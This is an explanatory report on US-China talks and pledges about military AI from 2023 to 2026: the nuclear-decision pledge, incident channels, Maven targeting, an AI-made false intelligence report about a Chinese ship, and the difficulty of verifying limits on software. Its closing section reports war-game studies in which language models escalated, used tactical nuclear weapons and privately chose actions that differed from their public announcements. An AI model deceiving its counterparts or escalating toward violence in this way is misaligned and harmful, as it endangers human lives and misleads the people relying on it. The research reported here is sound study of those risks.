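# US-China agreements on AI and whether they can restrain its military use

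## Military AI and the kinds of agreement rival states make

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs to choosing targets. The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers. Since 2023, their governments have promised to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to people, opened talks on AI and agreed to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

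How much promises like these can restrain two militaries depends partly on how the militaries use AI and partly on the kind of promise.

### Four military uses

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action after someone activates it. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three people. Kramer reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that its operators had programmed it to fly to the gas station, but that once it got close it picked its exact target without them, most likely the propane tanks. Ukrainian investigators inferred this from wreckage. The drones in this series of attacks had no antennas through which a pilot could steer them, and the code on the onboard computer showed which kinds of object the drone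 would attack. The US chip maker Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it made the computer. Most of the remaining evidence comes from one side in the war, though an analyst in Washington also took the computer as proof that Russia was experimenting with such weapons.

In Zaporizhzhia, people had already chosen the gas station, so the software had only a narrow choice to make. This is common among weapons of this type, including older ones. Israel has fielded the Harpy, which circles over an area and dives at radars, since the 1990s. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a newer Swedish drone also picked and struck its own target, but relied on a map that a person had drawn. Humans made part of the decision to strike with each of these weapons.

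Decision-support systems analyse data and recommend targets or courses of action, but people decide whether to approve them and carry out any attack. The best-known example is Maven Smart System, a US platform from the software company Palantir. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what they could have managed without it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. By 8 April the White House count had passed 13,000 targets, and senior officials said that Maven had identified the priority ones and helped to choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

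Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, wrote in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. A paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with his statement and describes an army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. A thousand targets in a day is about one every 86 seconds, though many people work at once, so the rate doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target. The pace is still a reason why automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking) matters so much for this kind of software.

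AI also sorts data from satellites, radars and intercepted messages, and flags signs of an attack. A mistake at this stage distorts the judgement of the people in charge before any weapon moves. War on the Rocks, a US website on defence and strategy, quotes a claim that Washington and Beijing came close to war in the spring of 2026, while US forces were fighting Iran, because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI and that turned out to be wrong. How close the two countries came is hard to judge from outside. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce fluent statements with no basis in their data, and an analyst in a hurry may pass one on. Such an error would be most dangerous in early warning of a nuclear attack, because leaders may have only minutes to decide.

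States use cyber operations to break into, spy on or disrupt an opponent's computers, and AI can help find weak points and write the code that exploits them. Bessent said in the same November interview that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were already being used in cyberattacks. He named no attack in the remarks Reuters carried, and he had an interest in making the claim because he was arguing that US laboratories must keep their lead. Firm public evidence is scarcer than for drones because a cyberattack leaves no wreckage to photograph.

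### Why an agreement on AI is harder to frame than one on missiles

Cold War negotiators negotiated over objects that inspectors could count and measure, even in hard cases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts how experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, see no counterpart for AI, because researchers can't yet examine a model's inner workings and produce a finding that experts everywhere would accept.

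Limits on military AI are hard to verify because AI is software. Two drones can have the same airframe, sensors and warhead even though only one chooses its own targets. Even if inspectors could read the code, they would learn only what it was on the day of the visit. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, note that a state could update the software after the inspectors left, which takes far less time than building another missile. Most proposals for getting around this involve monitoring the chips on which AI runs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, cites one scholar who thinks the problem could be reduced to a size that nuclear inspectors have handled before.

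AI is also general-purpose. Lamberth and Scharre compare it to electricity, and they liken a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", a ban whose scope nobody could have defined. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises, ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. Limits work best on technologies that are easy to distinguish and not widely integrated, such as long-range missiles. The military and civilian versions of general-purpose AI are nearly identical and will probably be everywhere, so an inspector would need to see a great deal of a country's ordinary life to verify that it was complying. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, is a model that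 Nvidia sells to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia, but resellers stock it widely. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

Governments ran the nuclear programmes, but private companies lead AI development, and they compete with one another for reasons that may have little to do with national interest, a point that Fujimoto and Benz take from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Maven incorporates Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic, and before the strikes on Iran began, the Pentagon and Anthropic were already in tense talks over how the armed forces could use it, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. An agreement on AI between two governments therefore covers products that neither of them designed and that companies revise faster than diplomats can negotiate.

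None of this rules out agreement on particular uses. Lamberth and Scharre point out that states did regulate specific products of industrialisation, including submarines and poison gas, with mixed results, often because they guessed wrong about where the technology was going. The rules in force before the First World War outlawed gas only when it was delivered by projectiles, so Germany's release of chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 was technically allowed. The later ban on blinding lasers has held up better. It prohibits weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power, so it didn't depend on a forecast of how lasers would develop. A pledge about who makes a military decision is somewhat similar, because it applies whatever software is used.

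### The security dilemma

Suspicion between the parties can undermine even a well-drafted rule. When one country builds up its defences, a rival that can't be sure of the motive may become alarmed and build up too. The first country then takes this response as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can arise even when neither country intends aggression.

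The United States and China are a current example. Trump has said of relations with China that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Each government can describe its own programme as insurance against the other's. According to an analysis in China-US Focus, each therefore fears falling behind and speeds up military investment, even though senior US officers have tried to signal restraint and Beijing says repeatedly that it wants no AI arms race. Motives are harder to judge with AI than with tanks or bombers because, according to Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, having the technology doesn't show how a state intends to use it. The same targeting software, for example, would help a state either repel an invasion fleet or support one.

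In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that any attempt by the United States and China to build confidence over AI requires efforts to move beyond the security dilemma. If that means trust has to come first, the Cold War is evidence against it. Washington and Moscow were still intense rivals when they set up their hotline in 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis, because both had been frightened by how easily they might blunder into war.

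### Statements, confidence-building measures and limits

Agreements between rival states vary in how firmly they commit each side. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes a range from mutual statements to binding agreements, along with confidence-building measures. These three types are enough to classify the US-China arrangements.

In a statement of principle, governments jointly declare what they believe or how they intend to behave. They give up no weapons, share no information and submit to no checks. They risk their reputation and perhaps some freedom to do the opposite in public. In Geneva in 1985, for example, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Such declarations can matter even without legal force. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has had little effect on whether restraint lasts. States broke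 binding treaties on poison gas in the First World War, while the superpowers refrained from deploying anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs without any formal agreement. States usually held back because they feared the other side would respond in kind. That fear restrains them only if each side can detect what the other is doing, which it often can't with software.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other without limiting their forces. Such steps generally rely on transparency, notification and monitoring, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021). A state that adopts one has to act on it, whether by giving notice of an exercise, answering a rival's call, or disclosing an awkward fact at a bad moment. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, for example, committed the US and Soviet navies to staying clear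 of each other's formations and signalling their manoeuvres.

States can drop confidence-building measures about as easily as they adopt them. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it would stop sharing the information on its armed forces called for by the Vienna Document, a European agreement. CNAS (2024), in a study of rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft, concedes that successful confidence-building measures have been rare. War on the Rocks is more hopeful. It doesn't expect such measures to deter an attack, but it argues that talking in a crisis is usually better than silence, and that a rival's sudden departure from agreed practices can serve as a warning.

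Arms control with verification is the most demanding kind of agreement for a state. It must limit weapons it would otherwise want and let its rival check its compliance, by inspection or from a distance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites, which the other could monitor with its own satellites. Governments often refuse verification because the information that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike. New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026, and according to War on the Rocks, the great powers have little appetite for a successor.

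War on the Rocks classes the US-China talks and the incident channel agreed in September 2026 as confidence-building measures, because they restrain neither country's AI and include no enforcement or verification. The promises about human control are harder to classify. Lamberth and Scharre define arms control broadly enough to include any agreement that controls how states employ weapons, and Bessent's version of the November promise, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved, sounds like a limit on use. But a week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how it would work. Without an agreed text or any means of checking compliance, such a limit is in practice a statement of principle. Each arrangement has to be judged by what the two governments have committed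 themselves to do, and by how much an agreement of its kind can achieve between two countries that are both arming with AI.

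## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2023

The United States and China have never signed an agreement with each other on AI. After a meeting, each government publishes its own account, called a readout, and the two often differ. If a commitment appears in both readouts in nearly the same words, negotiators probably agreed on the wording. When only one side reports a commitment, officials on the other side may remember the conversation differently or may not want to be held to the promise. Readouts create no legal duty, so the weight of a commitment depends on who announced it, in what form, and whether the other side repeated it.

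### Unofficial talks before the summits

Academics and retired officials from the two countries began discussing military AI about four years before their presidents did. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2. Participants speak only for themselves, but many have served in government and can brief former colleagues.

The best-known dialogue series on military AI, between Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), began in October 2019. John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who headed the Tsinghua centre, wrote jointly about the early rounds in December 2020. Participants had discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack, how people could keep effective oversight of these weapons, and how their use could comply with proportionality, the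 rule in the law of war that harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain.

In 2024 the two institutions published a glossary with shared definitions of AI terms. It may be the series' most practical result, because two armies that both promise human control could mean quite different things by the term. Participants have also proposed that the governments draw up a common list of the ways military AI can fail, so that each side could understand the other's warnings.

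Computer scientists hold their own series of talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose members include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they called for "red lines" that no AI system should cross. Two of these concern security: no system should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, and none should carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own.

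It's hard to tell how much of this reached the presidents. Human control over weapons was a theme of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks well before it appeared in a summit readout. But the US government had already made human control over nuclear decisions its policy in 2022, so its officials didn't need the experts to suggest the idea. The talks probably did more to teach Chinese and American specialists each other's vocabulary than to supply the text of any pledge.

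### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Official contact resumed in September 2023, when the two treasuries set up working groups on finance and the economy. The South China Morning Post's *China and US set up finance and economic discussion channels* cited sources who said the governments were also working towards a dialogue on arms control and AI. They described limited progress on restoring military contact, much of which Beijing had cut off in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

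Joe Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, California. Chinese texts usually call this the San Francisco summit. The White House wrote that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety through government talks, and Beijing listed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI among the results. The leaders also agreed to resume high-level military contacts. Some press reports before the summit had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but neither government announced any AI commitment beyond talks.

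The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation, and the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America led China's. Each side issued its own statement, and there was no joint one. The Americans wrote that they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about US restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides set no date for a second round, and none took place before Biden left office. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* described the Geneva meeting as the first formal bilateral talks on AI and said it was not thought to have covered nuclear decisions.

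The two countries cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 China co-sponsored a US resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. The US resolution applied only to non-military AI, which helps explain why so many governments could support it.

The United States and China made their first bilateral commitment on military AI in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted by Asia Financial. The official Chinese summary echoed the point. The pledge covers the decision to use the weapons but does not mention the rest of the nuclear system.

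In a second sentence, which drew less attention, the leaders stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". This wording covers all military AI, from logistics to drones, but names no practice that either military would have to give up. Either government could consider almost any of its own programmes prudent.

The Lima statement is still the strongest of the arrangements in one respect, because both governments made a specific written promise about military AI. But Biden had about two months left in office, and it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further talks. Nuclear talks between officials, which the two sides had briefly resumed in November 2023, had already stalled, and a senior US official was openly frustrated at China's response.

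### The dialogue restarts under Trump

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presented the result as a trade and economic deal. In the Chinese readout, Xi named AI, along with fighting telecoms fraud and infectious disease, as a field with good prospects for cooperation, but his remark committed neither side to anything.

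AI returned to the official agenda in May 2026, when Trump became the first US president to visit China since 2017. Answering a question at his daily briefing on 19 May, the week after the visit, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The South China Morning Post (2026) described it as a formal dialogue on improving AI governance. Xinhua's report of Guo's remarks includes no date or agenda for the dialogue.

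The US account, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), opens with an agreement to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Both governments have since repeated that phrase, and the AI talks are now part of this broader effort to steady relations. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina's specialist forum, hosted at Stanford University, described the promise of the new consultation channels as uncertain.

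The people in charge had changed too. Diplomats and science officials shaped the first AI dialogue, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai written soon after the May summit. Trade negotiators were now coordinating the subject, according to Reuters. The Fudan analysis attributes the change to the trade teams having the most regular and stable channel between the two capitals after many rounds of bargaining. It also predicts that the dialogue will lean towards trade-related matters such as export controls. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* names Bessent as the lead US official for relations with China. His counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade talks.

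This arrangement makes the two sides more likely to meet. It's less suited to military questions, because neither a treasury secretary nor a vice-premier for economic affairs can commit an army to a rule of engagement. The lists of participants aren't public, so defence officials may have been present.

The first meeting took place in New York over the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in the consultations as candid, in-depth and constructive. On 24 September the spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was not the first overall, since the Geneva talks had taken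 place two years earlier. Beijing seems to be treating the new talks as a fresh start, and its description does not connect them to Geneva or Lima.

According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News, Bessent and He chaired the session together. Their teams discussed the possible risks and public benefits of AI, agreed to create a channel for major AI incidents and planned to meet again before the end of the year. Bessent had made the channel his priority for the weekend, according to the Axios report *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The negotiators had done most of the work on AI by the time Trump and Xi met.

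### Two accounts of the September summit

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026 and met Trump at the White House on the 24th. Late on the 25th, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced an eight-point consensus, as Reuters' *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026) reported. AI is the seventh point in Xinhua's English text, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

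The two texts match almost sentence for sentence on AI. Both describe a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits", set a time for the next exchange and include a promise of a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The passages are too similar to have been written independently, so both governments can fairly be held to these commitments. The small differences show where each side wanted its own wording.

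The two governments use different names for the talks. The White House calls them the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while the Chinese text calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump prefers the new term because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to refer to the technology this way, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported. China's record of the summit lists no such agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

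The name could cause a practical problem because researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would exclude the faulty drone or false intelligence report that might actually start a crisis this year. The White House probably intended no such limit, since it uses the term for AI in general, but the channel's rules would still need to define which incidents count.

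The texts also differ on timing. The White House version has the next exchange occurring "by November 2026", and the Chinese version "in November 2026". The Korea Times took the American phrase to refer to the presidents' planned meeting in Shenzhen. The Chinese phrase fits either that meeting or a separate session between officials. The wording on the dialogue differs slightly too, as the White House wrote that the two countries had "established" it, whereas the Chinese text records that they agreed to establish it. In both texts, the countries promise only to create the channel, and Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

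Neither passage on AI mentions weapons or armed forces. According to a paragraph after the eight points in the Chinese document, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This could matter a good deal in an emergency, but the paragraph does not mention AI. At this stage the two governments were keeping civilian AI talks separate from military crisis talks.

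Trump didn't present the September agreement as a restraint. He said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What happened in Shenzhen

On 10 November, before the presidents met again, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said it should also cover ways of keeping human judgment "firmly in command" of the technology. An exchange of practices is a modest aim, and he didn't mention a military pledge in the remarks that The Straits Times reported.

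Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. That evening the Chinese government's website carried Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's view, not as something the presidents agreed, and doesn't mention military use. The account uses the phrase "the two sides agreed" for a decision to map out an action plan for the relationship, but not for AI.

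Bessent announced the pledge on military decisions the next day, in an interview with the US business channel CNBC after he had flown home. He called it one of the main achievements of the trip. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. These three versions differ in how many decisions they would cover. The Straits Times reported all three but gave no text of the pledge to check them against.

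Trump partly supported this account. At a press conference the same day, he announced that the two leaders had agreed to some "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent*, an article by Frudd (2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. He had also told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He thus confirmed that the presidents had discussed limits on AI, but he didn't mention military decisions in either remark. In Shenzhen, he had spoken against "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The White House didn't answer The Epoch Times's request for more information on the agreement.

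According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the pledge. China is not known to have confirmed or denied Bessent's wording. Xinhua published its account before he spoke, so it was not a reply to him. Beijing may have stayed silent because it accepts the pledge, or because it has nothing to gain by contradicting a US official over a principle that Xi broadly supports.

Both accounts are best explained if Xi made his general point about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent then described the exchange in military terms. The presidents may also have discussed military decisions directly and left them out of the public record. There is reason to doubt how firm any such understanding was, because Beijing included a promise about nuclear weapons in its own readout of the 2024 Lima meeting but published nothing comparable about other military decisions two years later.

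It is also unclear whether the separate November round took place as scheduled. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two governments had formally confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing for it through the trade consultation mechanism, while the two teams were still settling the agenda and participants. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese financial publication Caixin, still referred to the round as upcoming.

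If they did, military AI may not have been the main subject. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposed that the next round discuss what developers must do before they release a system. His proposal is close to the exchange on testing that Bessent had described two weeks earlier, and both concern commercial models. The presidents have another chance to put the Shenzhen pledge in writing in December, when Trump expects to host Xi at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami.

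The table sets out what each meeting produced. "Separate texts" means that each government published its own account.

| Date and place | Commitment on AI | Written or oral | Confirmed by | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside | Hold government talks on AI | Written, separate texts | Both | No |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | None; first formal talks | Written, separate texts | Both confirmed the talks | No |
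| 16 November 2024, Lima | Keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; develop military AI prudently and responsibly | Written, separate texts | Both | No |
| 30 October 2025, Busan | None known; Xi mentioned AI as a field for cooperation | Written, Chinese readout | China | No |
| May 2026, Beijing | Hold a dialogue between governments on AI | Oral, by a Chinese spokesman | China in May; both by September | No |
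| September 2026, New York | Create an incident channel and meet again; first session of the new dialogue | Oral, at the talks | Both, in the summit texts | No |
| 24 September 2026, Washington | Establish the AI Dialogue, with another exchange in or by November, and an incident channel | Written, separate texts | Both | No |
| 24 September 2026, Washington | Use the term "super intelligence" | Written, US fact sheet | United States | No |
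| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Oral, by Bessent on television | United States | No |

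## Keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands

In Lima, the United States and China made a one-sentence pledge to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the pledge comes between a sentence on AI safety and a looser one on military AI, but it doesn't mention AI. It would apply to any machine that could launch nuclear weapons unaided, from a language model to a simple electrical trigger. The two governments therefore don't have to agree on what counts as AI to judge whether a system breaks the pledge.

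The word "decision" greatly narrows the commitment, limiting it to the moment when someone chooses to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the satellites that report an attack, the software that helps judge whether the report is true, or the staff who tell a president his options. It also leaves out AI-guided conventional missiles and cyberattacks aimed at the other side's nuclear forces, although either could push a leader towards a nuclear decision.

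The readout doesn't define "control". A president who accepts a computer's recommendation in ten seconds is formally in control, just like one who studies the evidence for 20 minutes. The readout also doesn't specify which human has to decide. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, it would have passed launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost. Those officers would have made the final decision, so Perimeter might well have met the Lima standard.

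### From a sensor to a launch

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The US system is easier to understand than China's because Washington has published more about it. A missile launched from a silo in China would take about half an hour to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the US coast could arrive much sooner. Every step from the first alarm to the president's order has to fit into that time.

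Satellites would usually detect a missile attack first, from the heat of the rocket engines, and radars would pick up the missiles later. Software already has to separate launches from other sources of heat and light, and AI could do this better. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for launches and reported five US missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to begin with only five missiles. Better software might have spared him that decision, which is the strongest reason for using AI to detect launches.

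Officers then assess whether the signals amount to an attack. AI could combine the sensor data with intelligence on the rival's forces and estimate the probability that the attack is real. But no country has ever detected a nuclear missile attack on itself, so developers would have to train this software on tests and simulations, and couldn't know how it would perform in a real attack. Many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could distort the process and lead to a hasty launch, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

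If the warning seems real, planners give the president a list of options, which might range from waiting to a large strike. AI could assemble the list, estimate the damage from each option and rank them. Leaders under pressure rarely ask for something that isn't on the list, so drawing up the list is part of making the decision.

Advisers also have to predict what the rival will do next. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, describes two opposite effects AI could have on this work. It could widen the range of options leaders consider, which would help those who give too much weight to whatever they heard last, though weighing the extra options takes time. Or it could worsen groupthink, because an analyst may hesitate to challenge a system that everyone else believes to be all-knowing, and the group then accepts its output.

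The president then gives the order and proves his identity with a code. The Lima sentence clearly covers this step. Next, officers check that the order is genuine and pass it on, and crews launch the missiles. AI could help route and authenticate the messages, and an error there could cause a launch that nobody ordered. The pledge would forbid such a launch, but it has no rule about the systems that might cause it.

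### A false report about a Chinese ship

A case from the spring of 2026 shows how AI can mislead commanders who still make every decision themselves. During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN published the story on 18 September as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), and War on the Rocks repeated it.

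According to the Indian Express article *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot a mixture of classified signals intelligence and open-source information, including details from a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This second use probably did as much harm as the first, because officers are used to trusting reports in that format, and the format gave no sign that the central claim came from a chatbot.

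The military prepared to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned how the analyst had produced it, and discovered that the cargo was something else.

No named official has confirmed any of this, and nobody has published the report itself. According to Report (2026), a news agency in Azerbaijan, four of CNN's sources described the plans to intercept the vessel. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and one of those two and another source said that military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though The Indian Express attributes the two remarks to different people. CNN couldn't learn what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

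The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast, for its article *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department by policy doesn't comment on specific intelligence reports. Other outlets have repeated CNN's account without their own sources. The false report and the planned interception are fairly well attested for a story that rests entirely on anonymous officials, but the claim that war was close is the opinion of one or two people.

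An earlier case suggests that a boarding wouldn't necessarily have led to war. In 1993 US intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US forces shadowed the ship for weeks until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such cargo. Beijing was furious, but the two countries didn't fight. The 1993 inspection followed weeks of diplomacy, though, whereas in 2026 the US military was preparing an armed boarding in the middle of a war. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence services can make this kind of mistake without AI.

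AI mainly changed how quickly the error was made and how authoritative it seemed. One of CNN's sources said similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since these tools became common, and some officials said rapid adoption was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster. Different parts of the government also use different tools, with no common standards for checking their output.

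People took part at every stage of the episode and eventually stopped it, which is some evidence for the value of human control. But they stopped it because someone had time to ask where the claim had come from. In a nuclear alert, the officers assessing a warning may have only a few minutes to ask that, and the Lima pledge does not give them more time.

### Language models in simulated crises

Bad advice from AI is harder to observe than bad intelligence, because no government has published a record of a leader consulting AI in a nuclear crisis. Researchers have put language models into simulated crises and recorded the models' choices.

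In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same language model. On every turn, the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from opening negotiations to a nuclear strike. The simulations began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers tested five models, which Kritik Bakış's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (2025), a reposted magazine article, lists as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. All five escalated to some degree, often in sudden jumps that were hard to predict. Nuclear strikes were rare. The most violent model was GPT-4-Base, which hadn't had the training that makes commercial chatbots cautious.

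The study had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had more than 200 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis in teams, then ran the same crisis with language models. The humans and the models agreed on a good deal, but the models were more aggressive and changed their choices more when the researchers altered the scenario. The models were also poor at imitating differences between people. Telling a model that all the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to the result.

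*Artificial Instinct* (2024), a smaller exercise by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compared an AI-led US National Security Council with a human-led one in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The team playing China moved more aggressively against the AI council, apparently because that council seemed to be trying to minimise confrontation. The human council decided not to use force to defend the islands of Kinmen and Matsu, but it sent tougher signals, including escorts for ships running the Chinese blockade. The institute notes that the China team consisted of Americans, so its reactions may reflect American ideas about Beijing more than how Beijing would behave. Even so, an overly cautious adviser can also make a crisis worse if the other side notices.

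These studies used models that are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a game between two nuclear-armed superpowers. One side had better technology but weaker conventional forces, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

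On each turn, each side's model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. It chose from 30 options that Payne had described only in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and only that player knew it wasn't deliberate.

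At least one side made nuclear threats or similar signals in every game, and both did in 95 per cent. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Claude never reached it, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule had escalated a choice that was already extreme. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, once, on the fourth turn of a game built around the fear of a first strike.

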